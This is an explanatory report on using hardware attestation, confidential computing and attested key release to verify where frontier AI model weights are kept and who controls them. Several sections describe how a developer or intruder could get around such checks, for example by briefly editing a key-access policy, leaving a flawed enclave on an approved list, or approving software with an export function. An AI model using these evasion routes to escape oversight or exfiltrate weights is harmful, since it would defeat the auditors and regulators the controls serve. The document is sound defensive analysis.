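# Hardware attestation and confidential computing as evidence of where AI model weights are kept

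## What weight custody is and what attested hardware reports

Weight custody is control over where copies of an AI model's weights exist and who can use them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them and knows or can work out the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) can run the model. A custody claim is a developer's statement that usable copies of its weights exist only in specified, controlled environments.

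Two technologies might let an outside checker, such as a regulator, an auditor or a rival state, test a custody claim. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip. In remote attestation, that chip signs a report about the software it runs. Cloud customers already use both to hide their data from the company that owns the machines. It is harder to establish whether the same tools can show an outsider where a developer keeps its weights.

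### Why a copy matters

The American research organisation RAND (2024) explained in a report on securing model weights that the weights deserve more protection than other parts of an AI system because they combine everything expensive about a model, namely the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief therefore avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model, and can use it without the restrictions or monitoring that the developer applies to customers.

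An owner can change a leaked password but cannot recall or disable a stolen copy of model weights, because the copy runs without contacting the owner's servers. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. That count rests on press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

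Frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes, which helps defenders somewhat because a transfer of that size is easier to notice than the theft of a document. But a thief does not need the whole file. Models still perform decently when each weight keeps only four bits of precision, which shrinks a two-terabyte file stored at sixteen bits to half a terabyte. RAND also warned that in models built from many specialised parts, a quarter of the weights might be enough to give dangerous capabilities. It advised security teams to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its real size.

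### What outsiders have to go on now

Outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word about its weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that most outside assessments of AI companies rest on public information and public products. When a developer does give assessors more access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine information security, including the theft of models, and they grade audits on four levels of assurance. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and they judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A checker who suspects that a developer is lying about its weights would need an audit at the highest level.

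Access also depends heavily on the companies' consent. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, would not get to test new models from either company. That dispute concerned model behaviour rather than weight security, but a custody check would face the same obstacle. The same week, however, *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a news item on the Russian site iXBT, reported that OpenAI had set out rules for outside audits and would admit independent auditors to investigations of AI incidents. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that testing organisations and audit firms already have the necessary expertise, but that there is no system that requires and rewards its use.

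Attestation is attractive against this background because it promises evidence that does not pass through the developer's own account of itself.

### From encryption to attestation

Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on a disk (encryption at rest) or crossing a network (encryption in transit), but not weights in use. To answer a prompt, a processor has to multiply numbers by the weights, which normally requires their unencrypted values. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist, but according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the frontier developer Anthropic, they are not mature enough for the scale and speed of AI services. On a conventional server, the weights are therefore readable in memory while the model runs.

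A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to close this gap. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in a later security guide, describes an encryption engine that scrambles data before it goes into memory and unscrambles it only when a computation needs it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX each protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. Virtual machines protected this way are called confidential virtual machines.

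Confidential computing grew out of distrust of cloud operators. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that in a conventional cloud the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can read and write all of a customer's memory, as can a rogue employee or intruder who gains control of it. Cloud companies use background checks and access audits to restrain people, but these leave the access technically possible. SEV-SNP is instead designed to protect the customer's memory from a hostile hypervisor, which can still start, pause and stop the virtual machine but never has the encryption key for its memory.

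Encryption alone doesn't show the customer that a program is running inside a TEE. Mike Bursell, executive director of an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, illustrated this problem in the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. He imagines asking a colleague, Phil, to run a program inside a TEE, because Phil might otherwise tamper with it. Phil says he has done so, but Bursell wanted a TEE because he didn't trust Phil, so the evidence has to come from the chip.

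It starts with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software and settings that go into the TEE. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any bit of the input changes. SEV-SNP builds the fingerprint one page of memory at a time:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384 of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions)

Each step of the measurement includes the result of the previous one, so the final value depends on every measured byte, its location and the order of loading. The measurement typically covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, its start-up files and the processor's initial state. It does not cover anything the machine loads after start-up.

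A security processor on the chip then produces the attestation report, which is about one kilobyte long. The report contains the measurement, the firmware version, usually an identifier for the chip, and 64 bytes that the software inside the TEE can set to any value. The chip signs the report with its attestation key. A chain of certificates connects that key to the vendor. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's attestation key. The chip derives its attestation key from its firmware version and secrets fused into the silicon at manufacture. Trust in the report ultimately depends on those fused secrets and AMD's root certificate, which together are the root of trust.

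### One report, checked

Suppose a bank rents a confidential virtual machine to search its payments for fraud. Following the procedure that Asad and colleagues set out, the check would run like this:

1. The bank prepares the software and computes the measurement it expects to see.
2. It sends the virtual machine a fresh random number. The virtual machine asks the chip for a report with that number in the 64 free bytes.
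3. The bank reads the chip's identifier and firmware version from the report and downloads the matching certificates from AMD.
4. It checks each certificate against the one above it, compares the root with a copy it already holds, and looks for revocations.
5. It uses the chip's public key to verify the signature on the report.
6. It compares the contents with its expectations: the right measurement, debugging switched off, recent enough firmware, and its own random number, which rules out a replay of an old report.

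If everything matches, the bank can send its data. The bank can also have the virtual machine put a hash of the machine's connection key into the free bytes, so the bank can check that the encrypted connection ends inside the TEE.

A successful check shows that genuine AMD hardware started a particular set of bytes, but not that those bytes are safe. Asad and colleagues describe the measurement as establishing the software's identity rather than its behaviour, so software with a hidden back door still gets a valid report. The bank avoids this problem because it prepared the software itself.

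### RAND's recommendation

RAND applied confidential computing to model weights in a 2024 report that drew on interviews with 32 experts. The report defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs at level 1 to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Confidential computing first appears at level 4, which should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. Pattern Labs and Anthropic associate levels 4 and 5 with models that show dangerous capabilities. The experts disagreed about much at these levels, including how many people should have access to the weights, but they agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step. RAND still called it "nascent and not production-ready" in mid-2024.

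RAND attached conditions, because a TEE can serve many purposes and only some configurations protect weights. It asked for three assurances:

- The TEE includes protection against physical attacks. RAND noted that the versions then available in GPUs, the specialised chips that run large models, had none.
- A key generated inside the TEE, and stored only there, encrypts the weights.
- The TEE runs only code that someone has specified in advance, audited and signed. That code may decrypt the weights, run the model and output its answer, but it may not output the weights or the key.

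RAND wrote these measures for AI companies that want to improve their own security against theft. The measures do not by themselves give an outsider anything to inspect.

### When the owner is the party under examination

The hardware usually protects the owner of the secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a typical AI computation as involving the model's owner, the user who supplies the data, and the service provider that runs the machines. The model's owner wants to keep the weights from the other two, and it can audit the software and set the conditions for releasing the key. It has a strong reason to do this carefully because it would otherwise lose its own property.

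A custody claim reverses the usual roles, because the owner of the weights is now the party being checked, and the checker has never held the secret. The developer may write the software, hold the keys and own the machines, so powers that were harmless in the usual arrangement become ways to evade the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn, for example, that whoever can edit the access policy on a decryption key can in effect decrypt the weights. A model owner would worry about intruders or cloud staff gaining that power, while an outside checker also has to consider that the developer's own administrator may have it.

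SEV-SNP's design leaves invasive physical attacks on a running machine out of scope and relies on whoever hosts the hardware not to attempt them. When a developer runs its own data centre, it is relying on the developer itself not to attempt them.

How much the reversal matters depends on what the checker is worried about. The developer and the checker both want to prevent theft by a foreign intelligence service or a disgruntled employee, and attestation can help confirm that the promised protections are running. But if the checker is worried that the developer keeps a hidden copy or runs the model somewhere undeclared, it can't rely on the developer's self-interest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic touch on this case when they suggest that, for the most dangerous models, even the owner might have no direct access to the weights from the start of training, but they leave the design of such training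 out of scope.

### The custody claim in six parts

An attestation report covers only one machine, so it falls short of a custody claim, which covers every copy of the weights anywhere. Splitting the claim into six parts makes this gap easier to see. Each part has to be checked against different evidence, and the claim fails if any part is false.

(a) *These are the weights in question.* Weights normally load after start-up, so the launch measurement does not cover them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend a loading program that works for many models, so a frontier model and a small decoy could produce the same measurement. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a remedy in which an open-source server, itself covered by the measurement, hashes the weight file it loads and binds that hash into the attestation evidence. A checker who has examined the server's code can then trust the hash.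 Showing that the hashed file is the model the developer actually sells or uses takes further evidence.

(b) *The key goes only to approved software on approved hardware.* A service must examine an attestation report before it releases the key to the encrypted weights. The checker needs to know what rule the service applies and who can change that rule.

(c) *That software does not export the weights.* A measurement identifies a program, so somebody still has to read the source code closely and confirm that the running version matches it. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight on request, which looks harmless but lets anyone who calls it enough times copy the whole model.

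(d) *No other plaintext copy or key exists.* A plaintext copy is one that a person can read without a key. Weights trained outside a TEE start out as plaintext. Backups may preserve those plaintext weights, and RAND observed that researchers may copy weights to a separate server for convenience, leaving copies that nobody tracks. Even a flawless report from one machine doesn't show what is on another. The hardware provides less evidence for this part than for any of the other five.

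(e) *The hardware's signature can be trusted.* Anyone who extracts an attestation key can forge reports, and researchers have extracted the secret used to derive such keys from one generation of AMD processors.

(f) *All this stays true over time.* SEV-SNP measures the state of a machine at launch, and a later break-in leaves that measurement unchanged. Software updates and newly discovered flaws also make old evidence stale; Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Repairing a lapse restores most security properties, but it may not restore custody, because any copy made during the lapse still exists. A checker therefore needs evidence going back to when the weights first existed.

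## How encrypted weights are tied to approved machines

An attestation report restricts where a model's weights can run only if some service withholds something essential until it receives a satisfactory report. In attested key release, a key broker withholds the key that decrypts the weights. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary storage, because a machine that can't get the key can't use it.

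The technique arose from a commercial problem. Companies with sensitive records want to run the best models on machines they control, but developers don't want customers to copy those models. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture to address this, in which the developer ships the model encrypted, a service checks the customer's machine before releasing the key, and only the protected workload can read the weights. The stated aim is for the developer to keep "exclusive control" of the weights. An outside checker who doubts the developer therefore needs to know what the developer can do with that control.

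### Releasing the key step by step

The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic allows for two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The wrapped data key can travel with the weights, so the broker only has to process a short key rather than terabytes of weights. The wrapping key stays inside the broker, and a good broker performs only a few defined operations with it. Access to the weights then depends on the broker's permission rather than on knowing a secret.

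Suppose a developer wants to start its model on a new confidential virtual machine. The exchange would run like this:

1. The machine starts the serving software, and the chip records its measurement. The software copies in the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, neither of which it can read yet.
2. The software contacts the broker, which sends back a random challenge that is valid only once.
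3. The software generates a new pair of keys for this occasion. The private key stays in protected memory.
4. The software asks the chip for an attestation report that covers both the challenge and the new public key.
5. The broker checks the report as the bank did in the earlier example, and looks for the measurement on its list of accepted ones.
6. If everything passes, the broker unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the one-time public key and sends it to the machine.
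7. The software recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and loads the model.

The challenge and the one-time key defend against an intruder who controls the host computer. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, all of the TEE's traffic passes through software on the host, so the intruder can read and alter it. The challenge prevents replays, as the bank's random number does. Without the one-time key, the intruder could forward a genuine report from an uncompromised machine and read the data key in the broker's reply. With both in place, only the machine that made the request can use the reply, and the intruder can't substitute another public key without breaking the link to the chip's signature.

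This arrangement depends on the broker doing its checks properly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if a broker validates signatures incorrectly, an attacker can substitute a malicious program and still get the key. They also warn about debug mode, which lets outside software inspect a TEE. If a TEE can decrypt the weights in that mode, an attacker can probably extract them.

An approved machine can also run an unapproved program. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in c8s, the company's version of Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs in separate packages called containers. The launch measurement covers the virtual machine but not the containers, which start later. Two containers on one machine therefore present the same attestation, and a broker that checked only the launch measurement would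 let either fetch the other's secrets. The company had to give each workload its own identity. A container that runs a different program, or the same program with different start-up options, now gets the encrypted weights but no key. A checker who hears that keys go only to approved machines should therefore ask whether the rule also identifies the program that handles the weights.

### Bringing the GPU inside the boundary

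Frontier models run on GPUs, which are physically separate from the CPU that signs the report in the exchange above. The decrypted weights have to reach the GPU, which has its own memory and debugging features. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe extending the protection to the GPU through either native support in the GPU or a bridge from the CPU.

A GPU with native support isolates its own memory, switches off debugging and signs its own attestation reports. In principle, the broker could send the key directly to such a GPU, and the rest of the machine would only forward data it couldn't read. According to *C8s* (2026), a paper on the Kubernetes system, however, an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode needs a CPU that also supports confidential computing, and trust starts from that CPU. The CPU's TEE holds the decrypted weights and encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU. Intel's documentation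 for its attestation service (2026) likewise states that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE. When several GPUs share the work, encryption also covers NVLink, the fast connection between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Designers use a bridge when the GPU lacks these features or doesn't use them. They either have the CPU or hypervisor restrict access so that only the TEE can reach the GPU, or treat the whole virtual machine, with the GPU attached, as the TEE. The weights cross to the GPU unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight". A bridge also weakens a custody claim, because the weights are in the GPU's memory while in use, and a GPU without native attestation gives the checker no signed evidence about its own state.

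With native support, the broker receives a report from the CPU and another from each GPU, and it has to check that they describe the same machine. An operator could start an approved confidential virtual machine, attach a GPU with its protection switched off, and send in a report from a properly configured GPU elsewhere. Both reports would be genuine, so a broker that checked them separately could release the key to a machine whose actual GPU was unprotected.

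Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for the combined attestation result. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) say that a broker should release secrets only if the CPU, the virtual machine and every GPU are trusted and cryptographically bound to one another. One field records whether the parts are provably bound, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The field is optional, so a checker should require it and accept only "true".

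The draft also makes two assumptions that matter for large models. It assumes that the hardware stays the same after setup, because the attestation result describes the machine only when it produced the evidence. Adding a GPU later violates this assumption. The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data directly over links such as NVLink. A model of several terabytes has to be split across many GPUs that constantly exchange data, so the draft's trust model does not cover the usual setup for a frontier model, even though NVIDIA's newer hardware can encrypt those links. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also exclude links between GPUs from the scope of their design.

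Most brokers will rely on outside services for at least part of the GPU check. Intel's service checks the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, whose service compares it with reference values for approved firmware and drivers. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. Customers can run a local checking program instead, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Outsiders also have limited means of studying the GPU's side because NVIDIA publishes no full specification. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructed how it works from scattered sources and experiments.

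### Where the key broker runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the broker, and judge each from the point of view of the model's owner.

| Location of the broker | Advantages for the owner | Drawbacks for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | Most convenient; may already support rules based on attestation | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the owner's account there, can decrypt the weights |
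| A machine that the owner controls | An intruder in the cloud cannot edit the rules | The owner must build a secure broker, validate reports correctly and protect a connection over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE, alongside the model | The key never leaves protected memory, and no outside connection is necessary | Difficult to build, especially where the TEE has no permanent storage |

They read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring a broker inside the TEE. If the TEE has no permanent storage, the broker can keep the key in encrypted memory, but then the TEE has to run continuously.

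The ranking changes for an outside checker. A broker on the developer's own machine is a good defence against a dishonest cloud company, but it gives a dishonest developer control over both the rules and the machine that applies them. If the broker runs in a cloud company's key service, a third party operates it and could supply its own record of what happened, although the developer's administrators still set the rules. A broker inside the TEE looks best, because the rules can be part of the measured software, so that changing them changes the measurement. But when that software is updated, the old version has to hand the key to the new one before shutting down, and whoever decides which new version qualifies has the same power as someone who edits a policy.

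### Who can change the rules

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example of an intrusion into Amazon's cloud. An attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage folder, and looks up the key that protects them. The attacker then adds their own account to the key's access policy and decrypts the weights, without having to break into a TEE or forge an attestation report.

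The developer's own administrator could make the same policy change on instructions from management. The administrator could let an ordinary server decrypt the weights, then copy them and restore the old policy within minutes. A checker who read the policy the day before and the day after would see no difference, even though an unencrypted copy of the weights now existed.

An outsider can learn very little from a policy that the developer can change alone, however strict it looks on the day of inspection. The outsider needs to see every version of the policy and every release of the key, in a record that the developer can't rewrite. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the broker, and they suggest keeping the broker offline for especially risky models except when the service needs to decrypt the weights. These measures help a developer catch a rogue employee, but they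 help an outsider only if someone other than the developer keeps the log or controls the connection.

Old entries in the policy are dangerous too. If a developer retires a version of its serving software because of a security flaw but leaves its measurement on the accepted list, an attacker can start the flawed version on genuine hardware, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". A developer that wanted to copy its weights secretly could leave such an entry in place on purpose and claim it was an oversight if anyone noticed.

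### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for key-release policies. The developer preview includes a pre-1.0 specification, a Python toolkit and a public test suite. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the manifest "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*), so it has the same purpose as NVIDIA's architecture.

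Siddique explains the manifest's format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights, lists the accepted measurements of the serving software, and specifies the hardware evidence a machine must present. The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who operates the key broker, both sign it. The broker also keeps its own record of which manifest is in force, because an outdated manifest still has valid signatures.

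Authorisation under the manifest expires unless the protected software renews it at a set interval. If the software misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and erase its key. The custodian can therefore withdraw permission from a machine that is already running, which a single check at start-up would not allow. But this works only if the approved software does stop and erase the key. The Agentic AI Foundation article says that operators have to connect the renewal rule to their serving software and to a suitable clock, and that a change of status in the Python toolkit does not prove that the key has gone from memory.

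The format also records lineage, meaning which models derive from which. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore their hash, so a manifest that identified only the original file would not cover the fine-tuned version, which may be just as capable. A lineage record can link the two, but only if someone has entered the derived model.

The public tests check the protocol's logic but no hardware. Pogorelec reports that all 91 tests pass, with 32 at the first of the suite's four levels, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. The tests use synthetic certificates in place of the chip makers' real ones and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation article describes the suite as a self-test rather than independent certification. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, uses synthetic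 evidence and a placeholder key, and does not load a model.

OPAQUE says it has also run the key exchange on real hardware: an NVIDIA H100 GPU and separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The company's statement is the only evidence of those runs so far. It also says that two independent builds of its toolkit gave identical output across 5,948 files. This helps others confirm that they have the same toolkit, but it isn't evidence about the serving software that a developer might approve. Pogorelec notes that the manifest also doesn't protect against extracted attestation keys.

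### The same change, refused and approved

Suppose a developer licenses a model to an insurer, which runs it in its own data centre. The manifest lists one accepted measurement, which begins 7c1e. An engineer at the insurer adds a few lines to the serving software that copy the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk. The altered software has a different measurement, beginning 4fa9. When the machine requests the key, its chip is genuine, its signature is valid and its challenge is fresh, but 4fa9 is not in the manifest. The broker therefore withholds the key, and the insurer can't decrypt the weights.

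OPAQUE's demonstration reproduces this decision. The Agentic AI Foundation article reports a run with version 0.28.2 of the toolkit, in which the program verified both signatures on the manifest and released the placeholder key for the approved measurement. The program then sent a second request with a new challenge and a changed measurement. The broker refused it, reporting that the measurement was not among the accepted ones.

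Now suppose the developer runs the model itself, acts as its own custodian, and has its engineers write the same few lines of code. The developer adds 4fa9 to the accepted list and signs a new manifest in both roles. A machine starts the altered software and requests the key. The chip is genuine, the challenge is fresh and the measurement is on the list, so the broker seals the data key to that machine. The software decrypts the weights and copies them to the disk. Every component has worked as its designers intended, and the developer can remove 4fa9 from the list afterwards.

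The designers of these systems acknowledge the gap. The Agentic AI Foundation article notes that a program with an approved export function still has that function after attestation. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its guidance for running models on customers' machines, says the design does not protect against threats including a malicious software image from the model provider and a compromised key-release administrator. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* says operators should confirm, for example, that the key stays locked if someone alters the launch settings, uses an unapproved image or leaves the GPU outside confidential mode, but none of its tests checks for leaks from software that the developer has approved.

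### Sharing control with an outside custodian

One remedy is to require an outside custodian's consent for every new measurement, so the developer can't add 4fa9 on its own. Existing designs already include a party that could fill this role. The Weight Custody Manifest requires a custodian's signature, and NVIDIA's design separates the key-release authority, which keeps the reference values and applies the policy, from the people who administer the machines. Neither design guarantees that this party is independent of the developer.

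A rule requiring two signatures would not be enough if the developer still ran the broker, because software enforces the rule, and someone who controls the machine may be able to replace that software or take the wrapping key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise this objection to brokers run by anyone other than the model's owner, if only software rules protect the key. An outside checker has the same reason to object when the owner runs the broker. The custodian would therefore have to run the broker itself, verify a broker that runs inside a TEE, or hold part of the key.

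*EigenAI* (2026), a design for AI services whose results others can verify by rerunning the calculation, shows how a divided key can work. Several key servers each hold a share of the key, and no single server can reconstruct it. When a TEE requests the key, each server checks the TEE's attestation evidence before sending its share, and the TEE assembles the shares in its memory. *EigenAI* uses this method to protect users' requests rather than weights, but a developer and a custodian could divide a weight key the same way. The developer would then still need the custodian's share, even if it changed its own policy.

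Splitting the key does not help if the developer has already held all of it. A developer that encrypted the weights itself could have kept the data key or the original plaintext. RAND's requirement that the key originate inside the TEE prevents the developer from keeping a copy of the key, but only keeping the weights in TEEs from training onward would prevent it from keeping the plaintext. The custodian also has to review the code behind each measurement it approves, because the second signature adds no protection if the custodian signs whatever the developer submits.

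If those conditions held, joint control would close the gap in the example. To get the weights out through the key-release system, the developer would have to collude with the custodian or slip an export function past its review. Joint control would also give the developer some security, because a dishonest employee could no longer release the key alone, and an outside thief who wanted to change the policy would have to compromise two organisations.

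The drawback of joint control is that a second organisation, the custodian, becomes part of the developer's daily operations. The table in NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lists updates to firmware, the host's operating system, the hypervisor and GPU drivers as changes that can alter the evidence a machine produces. After such a change, the operator has to update the reference values before the broker releases production keys. A new version of the protected software needs new measurements and an approved policy change. NVIDIA's version of the table for containers adds the inference server, the program that runs the model and answers requests. The custodian would have to take part in many of these changes.

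Emergency repairs would be the hardest case. If researchers find a serious flaw in a driver, the developer will want to install the fix that day, but the repaired machines will have a new measurement and can't get the key until the custodian approves it. If approval takes a week, the developer must either keep running the flawed driver or shut down the affected machines. Letting the developer approve emergency fixes alone would avoid the delay, but joint control was meant to remove that power.

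The service would also depend on more outside systems. NVIDIA expects a workload to stop with an error if the key service is unavailable, and Intel's service issues no combined result if it gets no response from NVIDIA's. With renewable authorisation, machines already running face the same risk at every renewal. A long renewal interval would keep the model available through an outage, but would also let a machine keep running for longer after the custodian withdrew permission. The custodian could in effect switch off a commercial product, and a developer would probably resist giving that power to a regulator, let alone to a rival state.

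A developer may also be reluctant to show the custodian its serving software. NVIDIA suggests that the parties to a commercial deployment usually do not need unrestricted access to each other's source code if they agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules, but it accepts that some high-assurance deployments may need a source review. This exception applies to a custodian that exists because others distrust the developer, since the developer's signature on its own software shows only that the developer approved it.

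The general-purpose loading program that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend could reduce the custodian's workload. It might rarely need to change, in which case the custodian could review it thoroughly once and then approve new models without another review. It is unclear how much this would help a frontier developer. Developers have commercial reasons to keep making their inference software faster, and the custodian has to review that software too because it must read the plaintext weights.

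## What an outside checker must receive and verify

Anyone who reads an attestation report, like a custodian who approves a measurement, has to know what software the measurement stands for. Suppose a regulator receives a valid report from a developer's machine, with a measurement beginning 7c1e. The measurement is a hash, and nobody can recover the software from a hash, so the regulator can't tell from the report alone whether the machine is running a careful serving program or one that uploads the weights to a public website.

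A checker can give the measurement meaning in two ways, which Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, set out. It can compute the expected value itself, as the bank did in the earlier example, or get a list of acceptable values from an authority it trusts. The first way requires access to the software. The second requires confidence that the authority examined the software properly. A custody check also needs evidence about the weights and the timing:

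| What the checker needs | What it establishes | What a dishonest developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The source code, or a review by someone the checker trusts | What the program can do with the weights | Run a program with a hidden export function |
| A reproducible build | The reviewed source produces the measured program | Show clean source code and run something else |
| A transparency log | Which versions the developer approved, and when | Approve a bad version for an hour, then delete the entry |
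| A committed hash of the weights | Which model the machine loaded | Load a decoy |
| A fresh challenge | The machine produced the report after the checker asked | Replay an old report |

### From source code to an approved version

Compiling the same source code twice often gives two different programs, because compilers may insert the date or folder names and different versions of a library produce different bytes. Even if the developer supplies the real source code, a checker who compiles it will often get a measurement that doesn't match the one in the attestation report. To make the build reproducible, the developer fixes the version of every tool and library and removes accidental differences such as dates, so that anyone who follows the instructions gets the same bytes. The checker also needs the firmware and start-up settings, because the measurement covers them too.

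A transparency log lets a checker detect whether entries in the approved list have been changed or deleted. The log's operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains. This value, the root, depends on every entry, and the operator signs it. A checker who kept last month's root can ask for a short proof that this month's log still contains all the old entries in the same order. If the developer had deleted the entry for measurement 4fa9 since then, the operator couldn't produce that proof. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so checkers need to compare the roots they receive.

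The log restricts the developer only if some part of the system blocks unlogged software. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, users' devices communicate only with machines whose measurements match the public log, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. No user device does this check for weights, so the key broker would have to enforce the rule. Otherwise, the developer could run an unlogged version without anyone noticing.

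### Identifying weights without revealing them

A developer can commit to a model by publishing the hash of its weights. A SHA-384 hash is 48 bytes long, even for a two-terabyte file, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The developer can't substitute another model later, because nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. Approved software inside the TEE reports the hash of the file it loaded, and the checker compares that hash with the published one.

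Two hashes match only if the weights are identical. Changing one bit in one weight barely changes the model's behaviour but produces a completely different hash. A checker can therefore use a hash to confirm that a machine loaded the declared model, but a search for the same hash elsewhere would miss a trivially altered copy. Routine work such as fine-tuning also changes the hash, as does quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision.

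*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) showed how to link such versions. In an optional step before testing, a TEE quantises the model and attests that the quantised file, identified by its hash, came from the original file, identified by its own hash. The paper's main aim was to let people verify a model's test results when the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the test questions. For the test, a TEE starts from a published software image, generates a key pair and attests to the public key. The developer encrypts the model for that TEE, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions. The TEE hashes everything, runs the test in a sandbox (a restricted area that contains misbehaving code), and issues a report that ties the hashes to the score. The report then goes into a transparency log.

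A prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors, without a GPU. The model had eight billion weights, stored at four bits each. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for a higher-precision version on a GPU.

The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on the GPU. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a cost of 21.7 times GPU inference, but that ratio matches the run without an enclave. At their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They left a version on GPUs with confidential computing for future work, and expect its overhead to be as low as five times.

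Chantasantitam and colleagues did use such a GPU, an NVIDIA H100 attached to an Intel TDX virtual machine, and measured less than 11% overhead for common operations. The two results aren't directly comparable. Chantasantitam and colleagues aimed to keep overhead low relative to confidential computing on the same equipment, so their figure seems to leave out the overhead of confidential computing itself.

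Their system attests to relationships between an operation, its inputs and its outputs, for example that fine-tuning model A on a certain dataset produced model B. Training data posed a difficulty because it may not fit in protected memory. It stays on a disk that the machine's operator controls, and the training program reads it in random order, while an ordinary hash of a sequence depends on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a hash that ignores order. In its simplest form, such a hash adds up the hashes of the individual records:

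H(dataset) = h(record 1) + h(record 2) + ... + h(record n), modulo a large number

The software updates the total each time it reads a record, so a record that the operator has altered on disk changes the result.

Attested operations like these could supply the lineage records that someone must otherwise enter in the Weight Custody Manifest. But they describe particular runs, and both designs allow the model to exist elsewhere. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues built, the developer uploads a model it already holds, and after quantisation the TEE returns the new version, encrypted with a key the developer chose. In the other design, untrusted host software saves the inputs, which can include the model, to disk before the TEE reads them. This matters little for an audit of a model's properties, but it means a developer could produce a complete set of valid reports and still hold any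 number of undeclared copies.

### Whether approved software can leak the weights

The quantisation step is also an approved export function, because the software sends a usable model out of the TEE on purpose. A frontier developer's serving software may also need to move weights, for instance to start more machines when demand rises. So a reviewer has to establish that every code path that transmits weights leads only to another attested TEE. If the destination comes from a settings file that the measurement doesn't cover, the developer can redirect the weights without changing the measurement.

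Bugs that expose the weights are harder to find than functions that export them. Serving software takes input from strangers and passes it through many layers, including a web server, a scheduler, mathematical libraries and a GPU driver. A bug in any layer that can reach the weights might let an attacker read them by sending a carefully constructed request.

Software that checks attestation has bugs too. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists two that vendors disclosed in August 2026, both with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data, could accept AMD evidence in which the free bytes were empty or missing. Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, generated policies that failed to detect some substituted software images. Both programs are built for security and are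 much smaller than a frontier model's serving stack, yet they still had serious flaws. A reviewer who reports finding no way to extract the weights has therefore lowered the risk but hasn't ruled it out.

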